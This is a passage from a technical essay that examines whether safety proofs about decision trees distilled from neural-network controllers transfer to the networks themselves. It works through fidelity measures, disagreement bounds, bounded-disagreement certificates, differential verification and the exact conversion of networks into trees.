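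The proof doesn't carry over to the network because training the tree to imitate the network doesn't guarantee that both choose the same actions. VIPER compares the two only at the states its training runs visit, and even there the tree may choose a different action. The training establishes nothing about the network's action at any other position in the start set.

Published cases show that either the distilled policy or its teacher network can fail where the other does not. The 31-node tree for toy Pong had a losing run that its teacher network did not have. Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they cannot tell whether the network has other losing runs. The network's perfect score doesn't rule them out, since the faulty tree also had a perfect score. In the Turtlebot tests by Jain and colleagues, the network was unsafe and the ensembles distilled from it were safe, so it would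 have been wrong to apply the result about the ensembles to the network.

Repairing the tree doesn't repair the network, and it can make the two policies disagree more often. Suppose a network in the running example pushes right everywhere below 0.8, and the tree copies it exactly. Both leave the safe set from 0.5. An engineer then moves the tree's threshold to 0 and proves the tree safe. The network still leaves the safe set from 0.5, and on the repaired tree's runs the two policies choose different actions at about half of all states. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues chose the extra node's action because it was safer. They don't report how it compares with the network's action, so the extra node may have brought the tree closer to the network or taken it further away.

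### A network that agrees 99.99 per cent of the time

Even a network that agrees very closely with the safe tree can be unsafe. Suppose a network copies the tree except that it pushes right whenever x is at least 0.49. If every start position in [−0.5, 0.5] is equally likely, 1 per cent of runs start in that range. From 0.49 the network moves the position to 0.739 and then to 1.013, so all these runs leave the safe set within two steps.

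The tree brings every start to within 0.35 of zero after one step, and the state never comes near 0.49 again. On the tree's own runs, the two policies can therefore disagree only at the first decision, and they do so in one run out of 100. With runs of 100 steps, that is one state in 10,000, or 99.99 per cent agreement. Runs of 1,000 steps raise agreement to 99.999 per cent by adding states near zero, where the policies agree anyway, but the network fails just as often.

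A sample might not reveal the difference. If someone takes 20,000 states from 200 of the tree's runs, there is a 13 per cent chance that no run starts at 0.49 or above. The measured fidelity would then be 100 per cent.

Conversely, a network can be safe even if it rarely agrees with the tree, because safety depends on where the disagreements occur and where they lead, which fidelity doesn't measure. A network that reverses the tree's push at every position within 0.27 of zero and copies it elsewhere agrees with the tree at only about 0.6 per cent of states over 100 steps of the tree's runs. But the reversed push takes 0.27 to 0.497, which is still inside [−0.5, 0.5], so this interval is an inductive invariant for the network too, and the network is safe forever. The other network fails from 1 per cent of starts despite 99.99 per cent agreement.

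### What a fidelity score measures

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of fidelity from older work on extracting rules from networks. Fidelity there is a probability over inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are compared. The paper uses an even grid over the state space when the space is small enough, and recorded states held out of training when it isn't. The choice makes a large difference for the network that goes wrong at 0.49.

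| Where the comparison takes place | Agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the safe set [−1, 1] | 74.5 |
| Evenly over the start set [−0.5, 0.5] | 99 |
| States in the network's own runs, up to 100 steps | 99.98 |
| States in the tree's own runs of 100 steps | 99.99 |

The safe set gives the lowest figure because it includes all positions between 0.5 and 1, which the tree never visits. Dahlin and colleagues noticed the same effect in cart-pole, where episodes start so close to zero that many of the grid's states may hardly ever occur in a run. They suggest this may be why agreement on the grid was not clearly related to reward for some of their copies.

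Perfect agreement on a validation set can be weak evidence that a distilled policy matches the network. In a simulated car race, Dahlin and colleagues trained kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. On single tracks, the better ones matched the network on every validation image, but the validation sets held only about 230 to 330 images, roughly one lap. With 95 per cent confidence, 231 images without a disagreement rule out only disagreement rates above 1.3 per cent, or about three per lap. That calculation treats the images as independent, but the evidence is weaker because the validation images came from the same laps as the training images, and neighbouring images look much alike.

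Equal reward doesn't mean that the tree and the network choose the same actions either. In mountain-car, the deeper trees that Dahlin and colleagues trained matched or slightly exceeded the network's average reward, and a tree that really outperforms the network can't be an exact copy of it.

Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, raise the different objection that the usual score ignores the order of the states. Once the two policies disagree, their runs separate, and any later agreement is on states that only one of them visits. The paper therefore uses the non-divergent path length, the number of steps until the first disagreement. The average length is the same whichever policy steers, because the two runs are identical up to that moment. For the network that goes wrong at 0.49, the average is 99 steps out of 100, since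 1 per cent of runs separate immediately and the others never do.

On cart-pole, Abdelzad and colleagues found that trees from VIPER and DAGGER disagreed with their network much more often than trees trained only on recordings of the network's own runs. The disagreement peaked within the first 20 steps, and the cart-pole property that Bastani and colleagues proved covers only ten. The tree in the proof can therefore be a poor stand-in for the network during the steps that the proof covers. This doesn't mean that VIPER works badly, since it aims at reward. Abdelzad and colleagues state that verifying the distilled tree doesn't verify the network.

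Their own algorithm trains the tree on each network run only up to and including the first disagreement. On Pong, cart-pole and mountain-car, these trees agreed with the network for longer than trees of similar or larger size trained on complete runs. In Pong, however, agreement is limited whatever the training method, because the software that turns screen images into a few numbers sometimes produces the same numbers for different situations. If the network acts differently in two such situations, a tree that receives only the numbers must disagree with it in at least one.

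### How much failure a disagreement rate can hide

A measured disagreement rate does allow a conclusion about the network, but only a statement of probability. Start the tree and the network from the same state and expose them to the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. If the network fails in a run where the tree doesn't, they must therefore have disagreed at some earlier step of that run. This gives

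P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + P(the two disagree at least once),

where all three probabilities refer to runs of H steps. The chance of at least one disagreement is no larger than the sum of the chances at each step. That sum equals H × ε, where ε is the share of states in the tree's runs at which the two policies disagree. So

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H × ε.

For the network that goes wrong at 0.49, the tree's failure rate is 0, H is 100 and ε is 0.0001. The bound is 1 per cent, which is exactly how often the network fails. No general formula that uses only these three numbers can give a smaller bound for these values, because that bound would be false for this network.

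The inequality holds only if ε is measured on states from runs of the tree or the network. Either works, because the two policies produce the same run until they first disagree. An average over a grid doesn't work, because real runs may spend most of their time in the few cells where the policies differ. The measured runs must also start from the same set of states as the runs in which the network will be used. If every run of the tree starts between −0.4 and 0.4, none reaches a position of 0.49, so the measured ε and the bound are both zero. The network still fails in 1 per cent of runs from the full start set.

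The proof about the tree covers every start position, whereas the bound for the network gives only a probability over random starts. Sampling can't restore the original guarantee, because no finite sample can establish that the disagreement rate ε is exactly zero. The bound also multiplies ε by the number of steps H, so keeping the added risk to 1 per cent over 200 steps requires the policies to disagree at no more than one state in 20,000.

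### Five drones and a bound of 420 per cent

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies the whole procedure to teams of drones. The networks steer the drones over a 20 × 20 grid, where the team has up to 200 steps to reach three fixed targets. The drones can exchange messages, each chosen from 128 codes.

Each drone has its own tree, with about 1,800 internal nodes. A tree that received only the drone's raw observations matched the network in 78.2 per cent of states. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 additional features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of identical messages received. With these features, agreement rose to 97.9 per cent on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs.

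They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker like Storm. For a team of five drones, 16 of 18 properties held. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. The two properties that failed concerned performance. The team reached all three targets in only 43.8 per cent of runs instead of the required 50, and the drones divided up their roles less often than required.

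PRISM analysed an approximate model of the trees. In each leaf, the model replaces the tree's action with a random one in some cases, about 6 per cent on average, to represent the samples that the leaf gets wrong. To keep the model small, PRISM looks at two drones at a time, while the other drones follow statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. The probabilities for the ten pairs are then added. Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify a probabilistic abstraction, not the networks themselves, and they don't claim that their figures err on the safe side.

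They also state the bound from the previous section with H = 200 and ε = 0.021, which limits the network's collision probability to 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420 per cent. They rightly call this vacuous, since no probability exceeds 100 per cent. The 2.1 per cent applies to a single drone, but the runs separate as soon as any of the five drones acts differently from its tree. The bound for the team therefore needs another factor of five, which raises it to about 21, or 2,100 per cent.

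The bound can be used to show that the network stays below the 1 per cent limit only if a single drone's tree disagrees with it at no more than 0.0035 per cent of states or, with five drones, each tree disagrees at no more than 0.0007 per cent. The test set is too small to establish either figure. Even with no disagreements in 20,000 independent samples, the 95 per cent upper limit on ε would be 0.015 per cent, which adds 3 percentage points over 200 steps.

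### Do the properties transfer?

Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with PRISM's.

| Property | PRISM's model of the trees | Networks in simulation | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | at most 1% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | at most 5% |
| The drones always keep their minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | at least 95% |
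| The team reaches at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | at least 95% |
| The team reaches all targets within 200 steps | 43.8% | 48.2% | at least 50% |
| The drones capture a target together | 82.4% | 86.1% | at least 75% |

They conclude that the safety properties "transfer" from the trees to the networks. But all the evidence about the networks is in the third column, which comes from running the networks. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes put the true rate between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, well below the limit. This estimate does not depend on the trees or PRISM, so it would be the same if PRISM had given 0.9 per cent or had never been run.

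The comparison shows that the two sets of numbers were close in this case. This is a useful check on the abstraction, but it doesn't justify skipping the simulation for the next network. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and loss of contact between drones, so it provides no evidence about the networks on those two.

The agreement is also a little less close than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They write that the safety deviations all lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but in each of the six rows the difference is larger than the interval given for it. For collisions it is only just larger, at 0.1 points against an interval of 0.09. Chance in the simulation is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, and the model and the networks do behave slightly differently.

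In every row the networks did better than the model. The random actions in the leaves account for part of this gap. Without them, PRISM's collision figure falls to 0.25 per cent and its boundary figure to 1.9 per cent, both closer to the simulation. A pessimistic model errs on the safe side, but the method does not ensure that the model will be pessimistic for other networks.

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close safety figures to where the disagreements occur. Only 7 per cent occur when another drone is within two cells, while 68 per cent occur in crowded areas with at least three neighbours in radio range. This is plausible, but a disagreement can cause danger that only appears later. In the running example, the network takes its wrong turn at 0.49, in the middle of the safe set, and leaves the set two steps later. It would also help to know how often drones come within two cells of each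 other. If that happens in only 3 per cent of states, the trees are less reliable there than elsewhere.

### A worst case that exceeds the limit

Adding up the collision probabilities for pairs of drones also adds up their errors. Farooq and Iqbal put the error for each pair at no more than 0.08 percentage points, so the errors for the 21 pairs in a team of seven could total 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1 per cent limit. Adding the estimated collision probability of 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent, although they write that the sum stays well below the limit. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.8 plus 0.3, or 1.1 per cent, which is also too high.

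The worst case is probably far too pessimistic. The estimated probabilities for individual pairs are between 0.008 and 0.042 per cent, so an error of 0.08 percentage points would be at least about twice as large as the quantity being estimated. A simulation with seven drones gave a collision rate of 0.38 per cent, close to the estimate of 0.41 per cent. However, 0.08 is how far the result moved when Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for their statistics, so it isn't a strict limit. The collision rate for seven drones is very likely below 1 per cent, but the evidence for this is the simulation, not the worst-case argument.

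### Why not test the network directly?

Anyone who can measure disagreement on simulated runs can usually run the network in the same simulator and count its failures, which is the more efficient test. In the running example, about 300 network runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails in less than 1 per cent of runs. Reaching the same conclusion through the tree takes 300 runs without a disagreement. Since the tree is proved safe, every run in which the network fails contains a disagreement, but many disagreements are harmless. Counting disagreements can therefore never give a lower estimate of the failure rate than counting failures from the same starts.

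Measuring disagreement is still worthwhile when it would be dangerous to let the network control the machine. An engineer can let the verified tree control the motor on a real machine while the network computes what it would have done at each step. If 300 such runs pass without a disagreement, the network's failure rate over the same horizon and from the same kind of starts is very probably below 1 per cent. The same bound applies to violations of any property that the tree satisfies on the real machine, including properties nobody thought to check.

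For the network that goes wrong at 0.49, this test has a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault within 300 runs. It works less well for policies that disagree often. If disagreements occurred independently on 2.1 per cent of steps, nearly 99 per cent of 200-step runs would raise an alarm, and few of the alarms would matter.

### How copies behave on unfamiliar inputs

After its first wrong push, the network in the running example is at 0.739, a position no run of the tree has reached, so a comparison on the tree's runs can't include it. Researchers have studied how well simplified copies match the original on unfamiliar inputs mostly with language models, where they replace part of a model with something simpler in order to understand it.

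Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to complete strings of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part that decides which earlier bracket the model attends to, reducing its internal description from 32 numbers to as few as four. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

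A simplified copy can also do better than the original. Friedman and colleagues made a copy of the model that attends only to the single most relevant bracket. It matched the original almost everywhere, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training. Judging the original by this copy would have overestimated it. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages.

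Later work on larger models suggests the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studied circuits, which are small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on some task when the rest is switched off. It compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. The circuit for each variant also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task, where 1 means that it matches the full model, but 0.27 on recalling the eighth item.

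Very small changes to the input can be enough to make a copy diverge from the network it imitates. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined replacement networks, which describe a model's activity as a short list of readable features. Researchers usually check these copies only on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. For one replacement network of the language model GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer fell to 0.27, where 1 means identical lists. Part of this change comes from the model itself, which changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of such replacements. But they also computed guaranteed limits on the distance between copy and model, and the gap was substantial and grew towards the later layers.

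None of these copies controls a machine, and researchers made them differently from a VIPER tree, so the numbers can't be used to predict how far a particular tree will stray. They do show that close agreement on familiar inputs doesn't reliably predict agreement on unfamiliar ones. This matters more for a controller than for a program that answers one question at a time, because a single different action can take the controller into unfamiliar states.

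### What happens inside the network

If someone proved the missing premise, that a network chooses the same action as the tree at every position, the safety proof would hold for the network's behaviour. It would still not show how the network computes its actions. One network might compare x with 0, as the tree does, while another might have memorised the right push for each of 1,000 short intervals. Both would produce the same runs and the same distilled tree, but they could respond very differently to further training. In the second network, training might make the push wrong in one interval and leave the other 999 unchanged.

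The tests by Rai and colleagues show that matching a model's behaviour reveals little about its mechanism. They searched for one circuit to explain a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as circuits made for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks in largely different ways. Someone who saw only the combined circuit and its high scores could have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

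A tree can also leave out information that its teacher network uses. The Atari Pong tree has no input for the opponent's paddle, so its branches can't show whether the network uses that paddle's position.

Training can make the tree and the network the same policy from the start. Topin, Milani and colleagues point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a tree fitted to a finished network can be arbitrarily worse than the network. They instead train a network that has to behave like a tree. Before each action, the network can run tests on the state, each of which compares one variable with a threshold and incurs a small penalty. It chooses its action only from the bounds these tests establish, without seeing the exact state.

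In the running example, the network would start with the information that x lies between −1 and 1. If it tests whether x is above 0 and the result is yes, it has only narrowed x to between 0 and 1, so it must output the same push at 0.3 as at 0.495. To treat positions above 0.49 differently, it would have to test whether x is above 0.49, and that test would appear in the tree.

To extract the tree, Topin and colleagues give the network the widest bounds. If it outputs a test, the test becomes a branch, and they repeat the procedure for both possible results. If it outputs an action, the action becomes a leaf. The tree matches the network's behaviour exactly, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network, under the same assumptions about dynamics, starting states and horizon. However, this works only for a network trained this way from the beginning, so it can't supply the missing premise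 for an existing teacher.

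## Could a certificate of bounded disagreement carry it over?

For a teacher network that already exists, the missing premise needs a separate proof about the network and the tree together. A disagreement certificate proves that the network's action stays within a stated distance of the tree's action for every state in a stated set. Measured fidelity can't replace the certificate, because a measurement covers only the sampled states. Two short theorems show what a certificate would have to contain.

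### Exact agreement where the tree goes

Let R be the tree's reachable set, all states the system can visit from the start set when the tree controls it. If the network chooses the same action as the tree at every state in R, both policies produce the same runs from every start state.

The proof is by induction. Both runs begin at the same start state, which is in R. Suppose that after t steps both are at the same state in R. The two policies choose the same action there, so the dynamics model gives the same next state. That state is also in R because the tree has visited it, and the argument repeats.

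Because the runs are identical, every property of the tree's runs also holds for the network's, whether it concerns safety or reaching a goal. Disagreements outside R are harmless, since neither policy ever reaches those states. If the theorem about the tree covers only n steps, the two policies need to agree only on the states that the tree can visit before step n. If the model includes an error term, R must contain every state that the tree can visit under any permitted error.

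This recovers part of the guarantee for the network that goes wrong at 0.49. From the smaller start set [−0.48, 0.48], the tree never leaves that interval, and the network matches the tree everywhere inside it. The network is therefore safe forever from those starts.

A verifier can rarely compute R exactly. It works with a larger set that contains R, such as an inductive invariant, and agreement on that set is also enough. But the larger set may include states that no run visits, and a disagreement at one of them can make the certificate fail.

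Distilled trees will seldom meet the condition because each test in a tree compares one variable with a threshold. The line between the tree's actions is therefore a staircase, while a network's is usually slanted or curved. The cart-pole rule that Vasic and colleagues printed, for instance, weighs four variables against each other. Take a square in which the network's action changes along the diagonal. A staircase of n equal steps gives a different action on 1/(4n) of the area, which is 1 per cent for 25 steps and 0.1 per cent for 250, but never zero. To meet the condition, the runs would have to avoid all the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal. But many controllers hold the system close to the line where the action changes, as the tree in the running example does when it hops about near zero.

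### A tolerance for continuous actions

If actions can vary continuously, the network does not have to match the tree exactly. Suppose the motor in the running example accepts any push u between −1 and 1. Let I be a set of states that contains the start set, and suppose the tree keeps the system in I even when each of its actions is off by up to d. If the network's action differs from the tree's by at most d at every state in I, the network also keeps the system in I forever.

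The proof is that at any state in I, the network's action equals the tree's action plus an error of at most d, so the next state is also in I.

In the running example, the invariant [−0.5, 0.5] tolerates an error of 0.15 per step in the position. An error in the action changes the next position by only 0.2 times as much, so d can be as large as 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. Errors in the dynamics model use up the same margin. If e is the model's error per step, the condition is

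0.2d + e ≤ 0.15.

With a model error of 0.05, the network may differ from the tree by at most 0.5.

This theorem carries over fewer guarantees than the one about exact agreement, because the two policies' runs can diverge inside I. For example, a policy that pushes inward with a strength of 0.25 everywhere differs from the tree by exactly 0.75, so it passes. If the position starts at 0.5, this policy keeps it there forever, whereas the tree brings it to within 0.2 of zero in two steps. The theorem therefore carries over the guarantee of staying inside the invariant, but not the guarantee of getting close to zero.

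### Why no continuous network passes

No continuous network can meet the tolerance of 0.75. The tree outputs +1 just to the left of zero and −1 at zero, but a continuous network's output hardly changes between those two points. At one of them, the network must therefore differ from the tree by at least 1, or by an amount arbitrarily close to 1. Networks made of the common ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, are always continuous.

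Here is one with two such units:

N(x) = 1 − max(0, 4x + 1) + max(0, 4x − 1).

The network's output is −4x between −0.25 and 0.25, −1 above that range and +1 below it. Outside the range, its output matches the tree's. Near zero the two differ by up to 1, so the certificate fails. Yet the network controls the system better than the tree. Starting from 0.1, the state moves to 0.03 and then to 0.009 under the network, but never settles under the tree.

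The certificate fails because it sets the same limit on disagreement at every state, while some states can tolerate more disagreement than others. For a position within about 0.27 of zero, any action is safe, because even a full push in the wrong direction moves the position to at most 1.1 × 0.27 + 0.2, just under 0.5. At 0.5 the next position is 0.55 + 0.2u, so the action must be −0.25 or lower. For positions x between 0.27 and 0.5, the highest action that keeps the position inside the invariant is 2.5 − 5.5x. The rule for negative positions is the mirror image.

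A certificate could use this by allowing a disagreement of 2 near zero and 0.75 at the edge. But then it simply lists the actions that keep the system inside the invariant, and the tree's own action no longer plays any part. The useful condition is

for every x in I, the next state f(x, N(x)) is also in I.

This is the definition of an inductive invariant with the network in place of the tree. It covers a single step and doesn't involve the tree, which was used to supply I.

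Suppose the motor again has only two settings, −1 and +1. The tree keeps the position inside each of the following intervals, but a network's freedom depends heavily on which one we choose as I.

| Invariant | Either push is allowed up to | Share of the interval where the network is free | Weakest inward push allowed at the edge, if the motor is continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 0.2] | 0 | 0% | 0.1 |
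| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.27 | 55% | 0.25 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.73 | 73% | 0.5 |

With the smallest interval, a network with two actions would have to copy the tree at every position except zero. Set propagation aims for the smallest set it can find, because a small set is most likely to avoid the unsafe states. A set that fits the tree so tightly is a poor choice for a transfer to a network. But a large set isn't always better, since the network must then behave well at positions that may never have appeared in training, such as those between 0.5 and 1.

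A network that fails the check may still be safe, because a failure shows only that the chosen invariant doesn't work for that network. For example, the tree keeps the system inside both [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.35, 0.35], but the network that reverses the tree's push within 0.27 of zero passes with the first interval and fails with the second.

### One query for each leaf

Existing programs can run such a check. Marzari and colleagues explain that checking a single decision requires only a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, which an engineer can give to an ordinary network verifier. Engineers can write both in VNN-LIB, a standard file format for different verifiers. A leaf of the tree supplies a suitable region, because it is a box in which the tree's action doesn't change.

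A simple verifier bounds each unit of the two-unit network separately. On the leaf box [0, 0.5], the first unit outputs between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. From these ranges, the verifier computes that the network's output lies between −2 and 1, and the next position between −0.4 and 0.75. The check fails because 0.75 is outside the invariant. The computed range is too wide because the verifier treats the units as independent, although both depend on the same x.

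The verifier then halves the box and tries again. On [0, 0.25], the next position lies between −0.2 and 0.275, which passes. On [0.25, 0.5], the upper bound is 0.55, which fails, so the verifier halves that box too and gets upper bounds of 0.3125 and 0.45, which pass. On the negative side, two boxes are enough. The five passing calculations prove that the network keeps the position in [−0.5, 0.5] forever. Verifiers for larger networks use tighter ranges and better splits, but the number of pieces can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

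For a network that chooses among a few fixed actions, the check has two parts. The engineer first cuts the invariant into boxes and uses set propagation to find which actions keep every state in each box inside the invariant. This part doesn't involve the network, and it can account for nonlinear dynamics and model errors. The verifier then has to show that the network never chooses any other action in that box. In the running example with two actions, the verifier only has to check positions further than 0.27 from zero.

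The number of queries depends on how many leaves the tree has. The 31-node tree for toy Pong has 16 leaves, and the 177-node tree for the quadrotor has 89. In the drone experiment of Farooq and Iqbal, each drone's tree has about 1,800 leaves, so comparing the tree's action with the four alternatives in every leaf would take about 7,200 queries per drone. Those trees also take designed features as input, such as the distance to the nearest target. A box in those features isn't a box in the network's own inputs, so the engineer would have to translate each leaf before a verifier could use it.

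Another way is to round the input, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. With positions rounded to the nearest 0.01, the network in the running example has 101 inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and a computer can run it on all of them. Four variables with 100 values each give 100 million inputs, which is still feasible for a small network. The engineer must then check that each action is safe for all the real states that round to the same input, and install the rounding step together with the network.

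### Differential verification

A certificate that bounds the distance between two policies is more useful when both are networks. Engineers often shrink a network before installing it, by removing connections or storing weights with fewer digits, and want to know that the small version still behaves like the original. Proving this is called differential verification.

Analysing the two networks separately gives loose bounds on their difference. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtracting the ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1. The real difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. The separate ranges lose the fact that both functions receive the same x. Existing verifiers had this problem even when both networks were identical. One could not prove that the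 difference was near zero however long it ran, and another stopped without a proof after several hours. The paper's own tool, also called ReluDiff, needed less than a second.

ReluDiff pairs each unit of one network with the corresponding unit of the other. It then computes, layer by layer, how far the paired units can differ. If the final bound is too wide, the tool splits the input region along the variable that most affects the difference and repeats the calculation.

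Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It proved 745 of 842 bounds on the difference between the original and 16-bit networks, while neither of the two other tools, one of which was ReluVal, proved more than 413. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks, each with 300 hidden units, in under a minute. ReluVal took more than six hours and left eight undecided. On a handwritten-digit network with 4,096 hidden units, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could vary.

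Two networks with nearly equal outputs can still lead to different actions. The ACAS Xu networks give each of five manoeuvres a score between −0.5 and 0.5, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. Paulsen and colleagues proved bounds of 0.05 on the difference in outputs. If all five scores are within 0.05 of the original's, the advice is guaranteed to be the same only where the lowest score is more than 0.1 below the next lowest.

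In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study both kinds of equivalence: numerical outputs that differ by at most a given amount, and networks that make the same choice. They prove that deciding the second kind is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding the first or verifying a single network. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the differences between networks with zonotopes. It proved 150 numerical equivalences between ACAS Xu networks and their pruned versions, compared with 121 for the best competitor, and was typically about 15 times faster on the cases that both solved.

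Tracking the differences between the two networks didn't help the tool prove that they make the same choice, and even slowed it down. Teuber and colleagues explain that this is a limit of the approach. A bound on the difference guarantees the same choice only where the original network scores one option clearly above the rest, but the proof must also cover inputs where the top two scores are nearly tied.

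They therefore require the same choice only where the original network is confident. A confidence of 0.9, for example, means that the top score leads every other by at least ln 9, about 2.2. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 equivalences of this kind, while the leading general verifier proved 18.

This resembles the freedom near zero in the running example, since both let the policies disagree where the choice of action seems to matter little. But a network's confidence depends on its training and can be low at a state where only one action is safe, so a controller needs a condition derived from the dynamics.

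The theorem with the tolerance d does work for two continuous networks. Suppose an engineer compresses the two-unit network N by changing both weights of 4 to 3.9. The compressed network differs from N by at most 0.025 between −0.5 and 0.5. N moves every position in that interval to within 0.35 of zero, so it has the same tolerance as the tree, 0.75. The difference is within that tolerance, so the guarantee carries over to the compressed network without a new invariant or a new analysis of the dynamics.

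This method doesn't fit a distilled tree, although Teuber and colleagues list teacher-student training among the applications. They assume that both models are networks, and their tool and ReluDiff both analyze the two together, layer by layer. A tree has no layers to pair with the teacher's. An engineer could rewrite the tree as a network that gives the tree's action the highest score, but its weights would be unrelated to the teacher's. Teuber and colleagues warn that even between two networks, the advantage can shrink as the weights differ more.

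### Rewriting the network as a tree

Exact agreement is possible if someone derives the tree from the network's weights instead of training it on examples. The conversion by Chang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this for ReLU networks that choose the action with the highest score. They plan to verify the tree and deploy the network.

The conversion relies on the fact that a ReLU unit has only two modes, on and off. Once the mode of every unit is known, the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The algorithm builds the tree from the top in three ways:

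- If a unit can be on for some inputs that reach the current node and off for others, the node becomes a test that separates them.
- If every unit has a fixed mode but different actions can still win, the node becomes a test that compares two scores.
- If only one action can win, the node becomes a leaf with that action.

Before each test, a linear program checks that both branches can occur, so the algorithm creates no branch that an input could never reach.

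In the paper's example, a network has one hidden unit, which outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network chooses the highest-scoring of three actions, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. If x₁ is at most 0, it chooses the first action. If x₁ is positive, it chooses the third action when x₁ is above 0.001 and the first otherwise. The tree therefore has two tests and three leaves, and the second action doesn't appear in it because the network never chooses it.

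Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input. The first theorem above therefore applies everywhere, and a proof about this tree also holds for the network under the same dynamics model, start set and horizon. As with any tree, the proof still needs a margin for rounding near the thresholds.

The converted policy can be very large. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the maximum number of nodes grows polynomially with layer width, with an exponent of roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. By the paper's formula, a cart-pole network with two hidden layers of 8 units gives at most about 106,000 nodes, and one with two layers of 16 gives at most about 25 million. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the maximum is more than 10³⁹. These are worst cases, and all the conversions in the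 paper took less than a minute, but its networks were small. The largest it names has two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units.

The tests also differ from those of a distilled tree in that they compare weighted sums of all the inputs with a threshold. The leaves are therefore polyhedra instead of axis-aligned boxes, and set propagation loses the clean cuts that make it work well on ordinary trees.

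Converting the network to a tree doesn't remove the difficulty of long horizons either. Chang and colleagues first put all steps of a run into a single formula. On mountain-car, verifying a network with one hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds for horizons beyond 38 steps, and verifying its three-leaf tree exceeded that limit beyond 64. On cart-pole, they could not verify any controller within the limit for more than 10 steps. They got further by computing the reachable states one or two steps at a time, covering 200 steps of mountain-car and 25 of cart-pole. However, they confined the mountain-car starting positions to an interval 0.01 wide.

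### Stand-ins with a proven error

A verifier can also replace the network with a simple formula and prove how far the two can differ. On the leaf box [0, 0.5], the straight line −2x − 0.25 stays within 0.25 of the two-unit network. The next position therefore lies between 0.7x − 0.1 and 0.7x, so over the whole box it stays between −0.1 and 0.35, which is inside the invariant. One calculation now replaces three, because the formula keeps the connection between the position and the action.

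The error bound must hold at every point of the box, not only at sampled ones. One way to get such a bound is to compare the network and the formula on a grid and add a margin for the gaps, as Sangeerth and Jagtap do for simulators. With 51 samples spaced 0.01 apart, no point in the box is further than 0.005 from a sample. The network's output changes by at most 4 per unit of position and the formula's by 2, so their difference can exceed its value at the nearest sample by at most 6 × 0.005 = 0.03. The total error is then at most 0.28, and the proof still succeeds. With four variables, the same grid would take about 6.8 million samples per box.

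ReachNN, a tool for systems with a neural controller, fits polynomials in this way and derives the error from the network's maximum rate of change. A later tool, POLAR, avoids the grid by passing a polynomial with an error interval through the network layer by layer. Both tools then combine the result with the system's equations, much as Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the dynamics of a system with a tree controller.

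Such a formula is also a simplified copy of the network, but the verifier chooses it to match the network closely on one small box, without considering reward, and includes the remaining error in the analysis. The resulting proof therefore applies to the network, unlike a proof about a distilled tree. A polynomial is also continuous, so it doesn't have the tree's jump.

The approach is harder for networks that choose between a few fixed actions. Chang and colleagues point out that such networks tend to amplify the errors of the analysis. If two scores are nearly equal, a small error in either means the verifier can't tell which action the network will choose, so it has to follow both. This does little harm near zero in the running example, where both pushes are safe, but the number of cases can grow quickly over many steps.

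### A network certified against its table

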